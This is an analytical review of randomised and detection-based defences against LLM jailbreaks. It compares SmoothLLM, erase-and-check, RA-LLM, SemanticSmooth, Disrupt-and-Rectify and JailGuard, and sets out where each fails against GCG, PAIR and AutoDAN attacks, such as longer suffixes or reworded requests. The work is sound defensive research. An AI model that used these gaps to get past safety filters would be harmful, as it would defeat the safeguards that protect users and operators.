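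Voting can also reduce accuracy in practice. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, check coding agents' work against individual requirements, nine times for each requirement. On the roughly one-fifth of requirements that the model got wrong more often than right, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 0% with nine. The zero was inevitable because the researchers used the same nine checks to select these requirements. Still, the 10.5% accuracy with a single vote shows that the model repeatedly made the same mistakes, which voting can't fix.

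The DSP is also only as reliable as the judge, because it is the probability that the judge scores the final reply as safe.

### Attacks that weaken gradually

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested the fragility assumption in 2025. They took 500 harmful requests, generated GCG and PAIR attacks against the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Vicuna, changed a varying number of characters and measured how often the attacks still worked. If the suffixes had been k-unstable, the success rate would have reached zero once enough characters changed. Instead, it fell quickly and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama-2 with swaps, they fitted this curve to the attack success rate after i edits:

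ASR(i) = 0.292 × e^(−0.376i) + 0.013

| Characters changed | Fitted success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 15.1% |
| 6 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 2.0% |
| 20 | 1.3% |

They explain the exponential shape by supposing that a suffix has a few critical characters and that each edit has the same independent chance of hitting one. The fitted curve implies a chance of about 31% per edit. This explanation doesn't account for the 1.3% floor, which they add to the formula separately. The floor was 4.3% with patches. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher, as expected of an attack that depends on meaning.

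SmoothLLM's original guarantee assumes that an edited attack never works. This makes the defence look better than it is, so Kumarappan and Mehrotra are wrong to call the assumption "overly conservative".

Their replacement allows for a residual success rate, ε. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, once at least k of its characters have changed, the attack still works with a probability of at most ε. To be cautious, they assume that every copy with fewer than k edits in the suffix jailbreaks the model. This gives

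α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k)

and the vote formula stays the same. Setting ε to zero brings back the original certificate, except that the new version ignores the small chance that a swap changes nothing.

The SmoothLLM paper illustrates the guarantee with an organisation that wants a defense success probability (DSP) of at least 95% for Llama-2 against GCG. With ε set to 0.05, k is 6, because the fitted curve of attack success drops below 5% at six edits. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and with q at 10% SmoothLLM swaps 24 of the 240 in each copy. The paper concludes that ten copies are typically sufficient.

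Ten is far more than the formula requires. The probability that at least six swaps land in the suffix is 0.978, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929.

| Copies | Guaranteed DSP |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% |
| 2 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 98.6% |
| 10 | 99.998% |

Two copies are enough to meet the target. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also give a less cautious bound, which uses the fitted curve to allow for the chance that a copy with fewer than six edits also defeats the attack. This raises α to 0.9496, so a single edited copy with no vote would almost meet the target. Their chart for this example uses a k of 8 instead of 6, but two copies would still meet the target, at 96.8%.

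The certificate is less useful for PAIR, although the SmoothLLM paper presents it as covering both attacks. The formula depends on how many edits land in the suffix, and a PAIR prompt has no separate suffix. If the whole prompt counts as the suffix, every edit lands in it, and the bound on α is 1 − ε. The hypergeometric step then contributes nothing, and the guarantee depends entirely on the measured success rate.

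### An average is not enough

A guaranteed DSP of 99.998% from a measured success rate of about 5% should raise suspicion. The problem is that Kumarappan and Mehrotra define ε for a single suffix, where the proof works, but read its value off a curve that averages over many attacks. Very different sets of attacks can produce the same average.

Suppose every copy gets at least six edits in the suffix and, averaged over 1,000 attacks, 5% of edited copies still jailbreak the model. That could happen in at least three ways:

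- Every suffix survives in 5% of its copies.
- One suffix in 20 survives in all of its copies, and the rest never survive.
- One suffix in 12 survives in 60% of its copies, and the rest never survive.

The table shows how many of the 1,000 attacks would get past SmoothLLM.

| Copies | Every suffix survives 5% of the time | 1 in 20 always survives | 1 in 12 survives 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
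| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 50 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 50 | 53 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 50 | 81 |

The vote formula with ε = 0.05 describes only the case where all suffixes are equally fragile. If a few suffixes survive every edit, extra copies don't help against them, because every copy contains the same suffix. In the last column, the defence improves with two copies because of the tie rule, then gets worse as more copies make a wrong majority more likely. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found a similar pattern in voting systems generally. More calls to a model improved results on easy questions and worsened them on hard ones, so results on a mixture of the two could first improve and then worsen as calls were added.

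Copies of one known suffix succeed or fail independently. When the defender doesn't know how much perturbation the suffix can withstand, the outcomes are no longer independent, because one copy's success is evidence that the others will succeed too.

If suffixes survive in an average of 5% of their copies, almost 10% of suffixes could still survive in more than half of theirs, and any of those would defeat a majority vote over enough copies. With many copies, the data in this example therefore support a guarantee of only about 90%, which is below the organisation's 95% target.

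There is some reason to think that attacks do vary. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the chance of a successful jailbreak as different for each prompt, and its formulas for repeated attempts on one request differ from those for attempts spread over many requests. The floor in Kumarappan and Mehrotra's curves may also reflect variation, if it comes from a few suffixes that survive almost any perturbation. But it could also come from a judge that misclassifies confused replies as jailbreaks, and the averaged curve doesn't show which explanation is right.

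The average may also include many suffixes that never worked. Extrapolating the fitted curve to zero edits gives a success rate of only about 31%. That could be because the first edit or two break most suffixes. But if it is because many suffixes never worked, the success rate after six edits among those that did would be about 14% instead of 4.4%.

Direct tests of the vote are better evidence than the certificate. Robey and colleagues measured attack success rates below 1% on Llama-2 and Vicuna, so few of those GCG suffixes can have survived in most copies of their prompts. SmoothLLM performed much worse on Qwen2.5, which is hard to explain if all the suffixes were fragile.

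Researchers could fix this by running many edited copies of each attack and reporting how many attacks succeed in more than half of their copies. Even two copies per attack would help. If every suffix survives 5% of the time, both copies will succeed for about 0.25% of attacks, while if 1 in 20 suffixes always survives and the rest never do, both will succeed for 5%. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) proves more generally that two answers per question are enough to put upper and lower limits on the accuracy of a vote of any size.

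### The Disrupt-and-Rectify theory

Lin and colleagues offer a more general analysis alongside their defence, which randomly edits a prompt and then repairs the text before the model processes it. The analysis covers any method that alters several copies of a prompt and takes a vote. It requires only α(q), the probability that the model refuses one copy after edits of strength q, and not a suffix or a value of k.

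They apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that limits how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. The vote succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ if

α(q) ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

For a DSP of 95% with ten copies, α(q) must be at least 0.89. As the number of copies N grows, the required α(q) falls towards one half.

The bound is not tight and this value of α(q) is not "required", contrary to what Lin and colleagues say. The exact binomial formula gives a DSP of 95% with ten copies once α reaches about 0.70. With fewer than six copies, their bound can't guarantee 95% because it would require α to exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability. Their lightweight version uses two copies, for which the exact formula guarantees 95% at an α of 0.78. An operator who knows α should use the binomial formula.

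They then need to connect α to the amount of editing, and this is where the theory becomes weak. They assume that

α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq

so the chance of refusal rises by at least L for each unit of editing. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, and this argument needs a minimum rate of increase. Nothing guarantees one. With α(0) at zero, as they assume, getting α to 0.89 at q = 10% would take a rise of about 9 percentage points for every 1% of the prompt edited. They never measure L.

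The paper's own tests suggest that L can be far too small. With ten copies and q at 10%, PAIR still succeeded 72% to 78% of the time against character edits and 50% to 60% of the time against word edits. For most of those attacks, α must have been well below what the theorem requires.

Lin and colleagues also use L to explain why their defence beats SmoothLLM. They argue that repairing the edited text changes it further, so the same amount of random editing has a larger effect. But they count the changes without considering whether these make a refusal more likely. A repair that restored the attacker's meaning in new words would change a lot of text and could make a refusal less likely. The defence did better than SmoothLLM in their experiments, but the theory doesn't establish why.

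The theory also has the problem with averages. Hoeffding's inequality is valid for one attack with its own α, but Lin and colleagues write α as a function of q alone, as if every attack responded to editing in the same way. Putting a benchmark average into the formula would repeat Kumarappan and Mehrotra's mistake.

A defender could instead estimate α for each incoming prompt by running the model on many edited copies of it. The estimate would soundly predict the vote on that prompt, but it would not apply to the next one, even if the attacker changed only a few characters. The image certificate does cover nearby inputs, because Cohen and colleagues proved a limit on how much a small alteration can change the vote.

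## Deleting, masking or rewriting the prompt

SmoothLLM's typos also damage harmless requests. Later defences instead delete tokens, mask them or have a model rewrite the prompt. Most still make several copies and combine the results, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the edit.

### Erasing tokens and checking what is left

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced erase-and-check, a detector whose guarantee doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is. It uses a guard model and a limit, d, on how many tokens to erase. Against adversarial suffixes, it works like this:

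1. Run the guard model on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the guard model on what is left.
3. Erase the last two tokens and do the same, and so on up to d.
4. Flag the prompt if the guard model calls any of these texts harmful.

The proof of the guarantee is very short. Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request. At some point, erase-and-check erases exactly as many tokens as the suffix contains, and the remainder is the original request. If the guard model flags that request, erase-and-check flags the whole prompt. So for every suffix of up to d tokens,

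P(erase-and-check flags request + suffix) ≥ P(guard model flags request)

Averaging both sides over a set of requests shows that the share of attacks erase-and-check catches is at least as large as the share of plain requests the guard model catches.

This means anyone can measure the guarantee without generating attacks. Kumar and colleagues tried two guard models on AdvBench. Llama 2, which they asked whether each request was harmful, flagged 92% of 520 requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained on 400 of the requests, flagged all of the other 120. A classifier with a true miss rate of about 2.5% could still miss none in a sample of that size.

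A guard model without the erasing step is easy to fool. Kumar and colleagues adapted GCG to attack the DistilBERT classifier directly, and adding 12 tokens cut its detection rate from 100% to zero.

The guarantee covers only attacks that add tokens and leave the request unchanged. A PAIR prompt rewords the request, so erasing tokens can't recover the plain version. An attacker can also use a suffix longer than d, or choose a request that the guard model doesn't recognise as harmful. AdvBench requests are blunt, so the figure may be lower than 92% for subtler ones.

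Kumar and colleagues also worked out that a guarantee based on a majority vote over the same remainders could cover suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, because most of the remainders would still contain part of a longer suffix. Erase-and-check flags a prompt if even one remainder is judged harmful. This rule is reasonable for catching attacks, since nobody gains by making a harmless prompt look harmful, but it makes false alarms more likely.

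### The cost of checking every remainder

The number of texts to check depends on where the attacker may add tokens. These are the figures for a 40-token prompt containing up to 20 adversarial tokens.

| Position of the adversarial tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

For a prompt of n tokens, the number of checks grows roughly in proportion to d for suffixes, nd for one inserted block, and nᵈ for scattered tokens. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, on prompts only about 14 tokens long, the DistilBERT version took 0.3 seconds per prompt to cover a block of up to 20 tokens, but 28 seconds to cover six scattered tokens.

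As with windowed perplexity filters, more checks mean more false alarms. If the guard model wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless texts, and its errors were independent, 611 checks would cause a false alarm for 46% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be smaller because the remainders overlap heavily. But cutting a harmless question short can make it sound alarming, as when "How do I kill a Python process?" becomes "How do I kill". Kumar and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by telling Llama 2 to treat short, incomplete requests as harmless and by training DistilBERT on truncated harmless prompts.

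With d at 20, the suffix version correctly passed 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. However, this was a very easy test, because ChatGPT wrote the prompts when asked for "safe and useful" ones, and they include questions about Marie Curie and supply and demand.

Ji and colleagues, who developed SemanticSmooth, got much worse results with erase-and-check on prompts with detailed instructions. It reduced the share of instructions that Vicuna followed from 46.8% to 22.9%, which they attribute to its high false positive rate. If blocked prompts count as failures and blocking was unrelated to a prompt's difficulty, erase-and-check blocked about half of the harmless prompts.

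Kumar and colleagues suggest three faster versions, none of which keeps the guarantee. One of them, RandEC, checks a random sample of the remainders. With a 30% sample, it caught over 90% of GCG attacks on the DistilBERT classifier. Such a sample includes the exact original request only about 30% of the time, so DistilBERT must often flag a request that still has a few suffix tokens attached or is missing its last few words.

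GreedyEC repeatedly erases the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful to a classifier. After nine rounds, it caught over 94% of the attacks and flagged fewer than 4% of harmless prompts. GradEC, which uses the classifier's gradients to choose tokens, caught only 76%.

### Dropping tokens at random

Cao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM*, avoid the need for a guard model by relying on the protected model's own refusals. Their defence, RA-LLM, has four steps:

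1. Run the model on the original prompt, and stop if it refuses.
2. Make 20 copies of the prompt and drop a random 30% of the tokens from each.
3. Generate about ten tokens of reply to each copy and look for the opening of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry".
4. Reject the prompt if more than 20% of the copies draw a refusal. Otherwise, return the answer to the original prompt.

A harmless user whose prompt passes therefore gets an answer to what they actually wrote, not to a garbled copy.

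The 20% threshold also makes RA-LLM much stricter than a majority vote. If the model refuses 30% of an attack's shortened copies, RA-LLM blocks the attack about 76% of the time, while a majority vote over 20 copies would block it about 5% of the time. However, dropping words can confuse the model. In Cao and colleagues' example, "Do you like apples?" becomes "Do you apples?", and the model may apologise for not understanding, which looks like a refusal. If 10% of a harmless prompt's copies drew such replies, RA-LLM would reject the prompt about 4% of the time.

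The measured results were good on both counts.

| Model and attack | Attack success, before → after | Harmless prompts answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, GCG | 98.7% → 10.7% | 99.3% → 98.7% |
| Guanaco, GCG | 96.0% → 6.7% | 95.3% → 92.0% |
| Vicuna, hand-written jailbreaks | 98.7% → 12.0% | 99.3% → 98.7% |
| GPT-3.5, hand-written jailbreaks | 82.0% → 8.0% | 99.3% → 99.3% |

The results on hand-written jailbreaks are more interesting, since a perplexity filter would miss most of these prompts. Cao and colleagues used the five most popular jailbreaks on a public website, each with 30 harmful requests. Five jailbreaks is a small sample, and the attackers had not tried to get past this defence.

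RA-LLM added about 4 seconds to Vicuna's average of 21 seconds per prompt. But Cao and colleagues timed it on attacks, where it can stop after five refusals. Harmless prompts rarely produce that many, so the added delay is probably longer for ordinary users.

Cao and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for RA-LLM to reject every attack of a given length. The condition uses the harmful request with blank padding of that length where the adversarial text would be. When tokens are dropped at random from this padded request, the model must refuse more than a fraction t + c of the results, where t is the rejection threshold and c is the probability that at least one adversarial token remains after the dropping.

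With the default settings, this guarantee can cover at most one adversarial token. For one token, c is 0.7 and t is 0.2, so the model must refuse more than 90% of the shortened requests. For two, c is above 0.91, so the required share is more than 100%, which is impossible. To cover a GCG suffix, which has about 20 tokens, RA-LLM would have to drop more than 92% of the prompt at the same threshold. The case for RA-LLM therefore depends on the experiments.

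### Hiding words and filling the gaps

Self-denoised smoothing hides random words in each of several copies of the prompt, then asks the model to fill in the gaps to avoid confusing it when it answers. The same model answers each completed copy, and the defence takes a vote. If more than about 60% of the words are hidden, the defence deletes the gaps instead, because the model's guesses would stray too far from the original. With ten copies, filling and answering take 20 calls to the model. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) introduced the method for classification tasks, and Ji, Hou and colleagues extended it to jailbreaks in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024).

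The certificate applies to classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. It guarantees that the label will stay the same if an attacker replaces up to a given percentage of the words. The logic resembles that of erase-and-check. When the random mask hides every word that the attacker replaced, the model receives the same input as it would have without the attack. If this happens often enough, and the vote's margin is large enough, the attacker can't change the winning label.

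With 5% of words replaced, self-denoising certified the correct label for 11.5% more film reviews and 26.3% more news articles than masking alone. The best masking rates at that setting were 70% and 80%. At those rates the method deletes the masked words instead of filling in new ones, so filling in words can't explain the gains.

The certificate doesn't cover jailbreaks, so Ji and colleagues tested those directly on Vicuna. They counted a defence as successful only if the model recognised the request as harmful and refused it, so a reply such as "I'm having difficulty understanding your question" counted as a failure. They also reported how often the model gave such confused replies. These figures are for prompts with 30% of the text edited.

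| Attack and defence | Refused as harmful | Confused reply | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, SmoothLLM | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| GCG, masking only | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| GCG, masking and filling | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR, SmoothLLM | 54% | 24% | 22% |
| PAIR, masking only | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| PAIR, masking and filling | 86% | 0% | 14% |

By Ji and colleagues' measure, SmoothLLM fails against 76% of the GCG attacks, but none of those attacks seems to have obtained a harmful answer. If the last column consists of harmful answers, filling the gaps at this level of editing replaced confused replies with proper refusals but gave no more protection than masking.

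That is still useful, because edits that make the model misinterpret an attack would presumably make it misinterpret a harmless request too. But Ji and colleagues measured performance on harmless inputs only for the classification tasks, where accuracy hardly changed.

### Hiding tokens but keeping the chat template

Masking is more complicated in a chatbot because the software puts the user's message inside a template, which contains the developer's instructions and markers that show where each turn begins and ends. If a random mask hides one of those markers, the model may misidentify the text it is supposed to answer.

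The 2026 method by Cheng and colleagues therefore leaves the template intact and hides only tokens from the user's message. It prevents later tokens from using information from the hidden ones, which requires access to the model's internals. The visible tokens keep their original positions, whereas deleting tokens would close the gaps and could change how the model reads the word order.

Ordinary models handle partly hidden prompts badly. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on such prompts to judge a request's safety from the visible tokens. With 70% of tokens visible, GCG's success rate fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and accuracy on harmless prompts fell from 96.5% to 94.1%. In the same comparison, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to 3.5%, but accuracy fell to 74.3%.

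The comparison is a bit unfair because the undefended model had no extra safety training. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning data included most of AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, so some of the improvement may come from teaching the model to refuse such requests rather than from masking.

The method is meant to certify that changing a limited number of the user's tokens can't alter the decision to refuse or comply. It certifies nothing when 70% of tokens are visible. The theorem also compares only prompts of the same length, counting the positions where they differ, so it covers replaced tokens but not the new tokens that a GCG suffix adds.

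Computing the certificates also required 100,000 masked copies of each prompt. Cheng and colleagues report a response time of about two seconds, presumably for a vote over far fewer copies.

### Rewriting the whole prompt

SemanticSmooth keeps SmoothLLM's vote but has the model rewrite each copy of the prompt instead of adding typos. Ji and colleagues use seven kinds of rewriting: correcting the spelling, changing verbs to the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, and reformatting the text with headings and lists. As with self-denoising, each copy needs one model call to rewrite it and another to answer it.

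A defence can choose the rewrite at random or with a small neural network that takes the prompt as input. Ji and colleagues trained this network to favour rewrites that led the language model to refuse attacks and answer harmless prompts correctly. The network learned to choose summarising or reformatting for prompts that looked like attacks, and mostly spelling correction or a change of verb tense for those that looked harmless.

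The following results are for attacks that researchers developed against the undefended models. AutoDAN here is an attack that improves hand-written jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and is unrelated to the suffix generator of the same name.

| Defence | Vicuna: GCG / PAIR / AutoDAN success | Vicuna: instructions followed | GPT-3.5: PAIR success | GPT-3.5: instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
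| None | 100% / 100% / 100% | 46.8% | 92% | 60.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% / 46% / 56% | 18.7% | 60% | 38.3% |
| SemanticSmooth, random rewrites | 8% / 44% / 44% | 30.7% | 38% | 48.4% |
| SemanticSmooth, chosen rewrites | 2% / 20% / 26% | 44.2% | 28% | 58.7% |

With chosen rewrites, SemanticSmooth is clearly the better defence, and it affects harmless users very little. When PAIR could revise its prompts against the defended model, it succeeded on 34% of requests against Vicuna with SemanticSmooth, compared with 48% with SmoothLLM and 76% with no defence.

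The version with random rewrites did much worse. On Vicuna, it stopped PAIR about as often as SmoothLLM did, and it reduced the model's ability to follow instructions by a third. Most of the improvement on Vicuna therefore comes from the network that chooses the rewrites. That network is in effect a detector, since it has to estimate whether a prompt is an attack to decide how drastically to rewrite it. An attack that the network classified as harmless would get only a light edit.

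The researchers trained the network on prompts from GCG, PAIR and the instruction benchmark in the table, though they used different prompts for training and testing. AutoDAN is therefore a better test of whether the network works on unfamiliar attacks, and the reduction from 44% to 26% suggests that it does. These figures come from the 2024 preprint. In a revised version published in December 2025, Ji and colleagues added manually written jailbreaks and claimed "strong robustness" instead of state-of-the-art results.

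When Vicuna paraphrased 100 prompts with GCG suffixes, 83 of the paraphrases turned the gibberish into a recognisable instruction, such as to answer as a poem or a piece of test code. People who were shown a reply to one GCG prompt beside two paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the suffixes seem to carry some meaning for the model, and a good paraphrase can preserve it. In the tests on Vicuna, 12% of GCG attacks still worked when SemanticSmooth used only paraphrases.

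### Breaking the text and then repairing it

Disrupt-and-Rectify smoothing, by Lin and colleagues, puts SmoothLLM's random edits and SemanticSmooth's rewrites together:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly edit some of the characters or words in each.
2. Have a model rewrite each damaged copy, using the same seven kinds of rewriting.
3. Run the protected model on the rewritten copies and judge whether each reply is a refusal.
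4. If more than half of the replies comply, answer the original prompt. Otherwise, return one of the refusals.

The rewriting might undo the random edits and restore the attack. Lin and colleagues argue that it won't, because the edits affect a few words while the rewriting changes the whole text. That is plausible for a GCG suffix, which is hard to reconstruct once broken, but less clear for a persuasive story, since a model can often repair a few damaged words from context.

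The table gives their results on Qwen2.5. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines several jailbreak strategies. SemanticSmooth and Disrupt-and-Rectify use a trained network to choose the rewrites.

| Defence on Qwen2.5 | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN-Turbo success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 32% | 60% | 61.6% |
| Erase-and-check | 10.3% | 6% | 34% | 34.4% |
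| SmoothLLM | 12.0% | 24% | 53% | 31.3% |
| SemanticSmooth | 2.4% | 14% | 46% | 56.2% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 1.0% | 10% | 38% | 58.0% |

Disrupt-and-Rectify beats SemanticSmooth in every column, though not by much. The largest gain was on GPT-3.5, where PAIR's success rate was 12% with Disrupt-and-Rectify and 24% with SemanticSmooth. When PAIR targeted the defended models directly, Disrupt-and-Rectify again did slightly better, with success rates of 12% against 16% on Qwen2.5 and 16% against 22% on GPT-3.5.

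The 10.3% for erase-and-check is odd, because its guarantee doesn't depend on which model it protects, and the method stopped every GCG attack on Vicuna and Llama-2. Perhaps Lin and colleagues used each model as its own safety filter.

To show that both stages matter, Disrupt-and-Rectify reports a test with the random edits but no rewriting, in which GCG's success rate on Qwen2.5 rose from 1.0% to 10.3%. But SemanticSmooth, which rewrites prompts without random edits, held the rate to 2.4%, so the rewriting provides most of the protection against GCG. The small gain in following instructions may also come from answering the original prompt when Disrupt-and-Rectify accepts one, rather than from combining the two stages. SemanticSmooth answers a rewritten copy.

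With ten copies, each prompt took 7.7 seconds, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single run. This elevenfold increase seems significant, though Lin and colleagues say it isn't. A version with two copies took 1.6 seconds and still kept GCG's success rate on Llama-2 at or below 1%. With two copies, however, a tie counts as a refusal, so one mistaken refusal blocks a harmless user. Lin and colleagues don't report how often that happened.

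### Swapping in synonyms

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is meant to produce stronger certificates for classification with less computation. It first uses a language model to rank the words in a text by importance and keeps only the top ones. It then makes 1,000 copies, replacing random words in each with synonyms, mostly from the lexical database WordNet. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps the largest group, on the theory that bad substitutions end up in the smaller ones. The final label is decided by a vote over the classifier's predictions for the remaining copies.

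Looking up synonyms is much faster than asking a language model to fill gaps. Wang and colleagues report that CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoising, and CluCERT also did somewhat better on the other measures. The certified radius is the number of words an attacker could replace without changing the result. The last column shows results for TextBugger, an attack that alters words to make a classifier give the wrong label.

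| Task and method | Average certified radius, in words | TextBugger success |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, self-denoising | 1.38 | 44.6% |
| Film reviews, CluCERT | 1.58 | 41.3% |
| News topics, self-denoising | 3.08 | 34.4% |
| News topics, CluCERT | 3.51 | 29.8% |

Grouping the copies contributed little to the radius. Without it, the averages were 1.51 and 3.38.

The certified radii are doubtful for a more basic reason. Like the proof for self-denoising, CluCERT's proof assumes that if the defence replaces every word the attacker changed, the edited copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. This is true when a model fills gaps using only the visible words, but not when the defence substitutes synonyms, because the choice of synonym depends on the word being replaced. If an attacker changes "thoughtful" to "rude", CluCERT will look up synonyms of "rude". The formula also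 contains a stability factor that Wang and colleagues estimate but don't prove a limit for. The radii therefore aren't guarantees, though the drop in TextBugger's success is evidence of robustness.

The abstract mentions jailbreak defence, but the experiments cover only film reviews, news topics and school mathematics problems, so it is unclear whether the method would help against jailbreaks.

### Breaking the attack and keeping the request

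All of these defences need an edit that destroys the attack but leaves the request understandable. Ji and colleagues tested each kind of rewriting separately, and their results show how hard it is to do both. Some of the results on Vicuna follow.

| Rewrite used for every copy | PAIR success | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 46.8% |
| Correct the spelling | 52% | 42.9% |
| Paraphrase | 40% | 40.7% |
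| Reformat | 34% | 35.8% |
| Summarise | 28% | 29.1% |

The rewrites that stop more attacks also lose more of what harmless users asked for. Cao and colleagues found a similar tradeoff with RA-LLM: when it dropped more tokens, it stopped more attacks, but the model also refused more harmless prompts.

RA-LLM and Disrupt-and-Rectify answer the original prompt after the vote, which protects the quality of the answer. But bad edits can still lead to the wrong vote. The defence may reject a harmless prompt if the edits confuse the model, and it passes the attacker's original text to the model if the edits leave a jailbreak working.

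A GCG suffix is easy to defend against, because an edit can break it and leave the request readable. A semantic jailbreak, such as a PAIR prompt, has no separate part to break. Summarising the prompt may remove the fictional setting that made the model comply, but it may also remove the setting from a request for help with a novel, where the model needs it to help.

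## Measuring disagreement between responses and sensitivity of refusal

Small changes to a jailbreak prompt often stop it from working, so the model may refuse some versions and answer others. SmoothLLM takes a vote and keeps only the majority reply, whereas the detectors JailGuard and Gradient Cuff compute a score from the effect of the changes. They block the prompt if the score is too high, and otherwise the model answers the original prompt.

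### How JailGuard compares replies

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JAILGUARD*, describe a detector that needs only the ability to send prompts and read replies. It works like this:

1. Make eight altered versions of the prompt and get the model's reply to each.
2. Turn each reply into a vector by averaging the vectors of its words, which are lists of numbers that place related words close together.
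3. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair of replies. It is 1 if their vectors point in the same direction and near 0 if they are unrelated.
4. For each reply, divide its similarities to all the replies by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
5. Compute the divergence between every two of these lists, and flag the prompt if any divergence reaches a threshold.

If Sᵢₖ is the similarity of replies i and k, the list for reply i is

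Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / (Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + Sᵢₙ)

and the divergence between replies i and j is

Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) × log[Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)]

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. The threshold is 0.02 for text and 0.025 for images.

Suppose JailGuard makes only three versions of a jailbreak. The first two replies give the harmful answer in similar words, and the third is a refusal.

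| Reply | Similarity to replies 1, 2 and 3 | After dividing by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.417, 0.375, 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.9, 1, 0.5 | 0.375, 0.417, 0.208 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 |

The divergence between replies 1 and 2 is 0.004. Between replies 1 and 3 it is 0.18 in one direction and 0.21 in the other, about ten times the threshold, so JailGuard flags the prompt. A majority vote would have chosen the harmful answer, two to one. If every pair of replies had a similarity of 0.9, every divergence would be about 0.004 and the prompt would pass.

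This method can miss an attack when the replies all agree. If every altered version of an attack fails, the eight refusals look alike and the divergence is close to zero. JailGuard therefore has a separate rule that flags a prompt if every reply contains a refusal phrase. It has no similar rule for a jailbreak that works in every version.

### Eighteen ways to alter an input

JailGuard has eight alterations for text and ten for images. The text alterations work at several levels:

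- Four edit characters at random, by replacing, inserting or deleting them or by adding punctuation.
- One replaces words with synonyms.
- One translates the whole prompt into a random language and back.
- Two are targeted versions of replacement and insertion, which edit some sentences more heavily than others.

The targeted versions count how often each word appears in the prompt and pick the three sentences whose words have the highest total count. Role-play jailbreaks tend to repeat a character's name and rules, which harmless prompts rarely do. The targeted versions then edit 2.5% of the characters in these sentences and 0.5% in the rest of the prompt, far less than the 10% that SmoothLLM often changes.

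For images, JailGuard can flip, rotate or crop the picture, cover a small patch, or change its colours or sharpness.

No single alteration works against every attack. Extra punctuation does little to disrupt a long role-play story. Translation disrupts such stories well, but it also changes the meaning of harmless prompts. JailGuard therefore picks an alteration at random for each copy of the prompt. For text, it uses targeted insertion 52% of the time, and punctuation and translation 24% of the time each.

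Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 with 6,000 harmless instructions and 4,000 attacks, half of them jailbreaks and half prompt injections. They kept only attacks that had worked on the model. Some of the false positive rates below were calculated from the precision they report.

| Method | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation only | 65.7% | 8.1% |
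| Synonyms only | 79.3% | 27.5% |
| Targeted insertion only | 79.2% | 11.6% |
| Translation only | 83.4% | 20.7% |
| JailGuard's combination | 86.1% | 13.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 45.0% | 6.1% |

The combination catches more attacks than any of its parts, but it flags more harmless prompts than targeted insertion alone. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, the combination would flag about 160 harmless prompts for each attack it caught.

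For images, the combination uses rotation, blurring and a reduction in the number of colours. It caught 88.3% of 400 attacks on MiniGPT-4, an early open model that accepts pictures, and flagged about 20.7% of 600 harmless inputs.

Both sets of results are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers used 70% of the same data to choose the thresholds and the mix of alterations. The text attacks included no GCG suffixes, so these figures don't measure how well JailGuard detects them.

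When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues kept JailGuard's altered copies but replaced the divergence with SmoothLLM's vote, the share of attacks caught fell from 86.1% to 41.8%. But the vote counts refusals, and a model that follows an injected instruction is unlikely to refuse any version of the prompt. If the vote caught none of the injections, it must have caught about 84% of the jailbreaks to reach 41.8% overall. Divergence may therefore outperform the vote mostly on injections.

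### Refusal loss

JailGuard compares the whole content of each reply. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, use only one fact about it, which is whether the model refused. Their detector samples N replies to the same prompt and searches each one for phrases such as "I cannot". It then computes the refusal loss:

f(x) = 1 − (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / N

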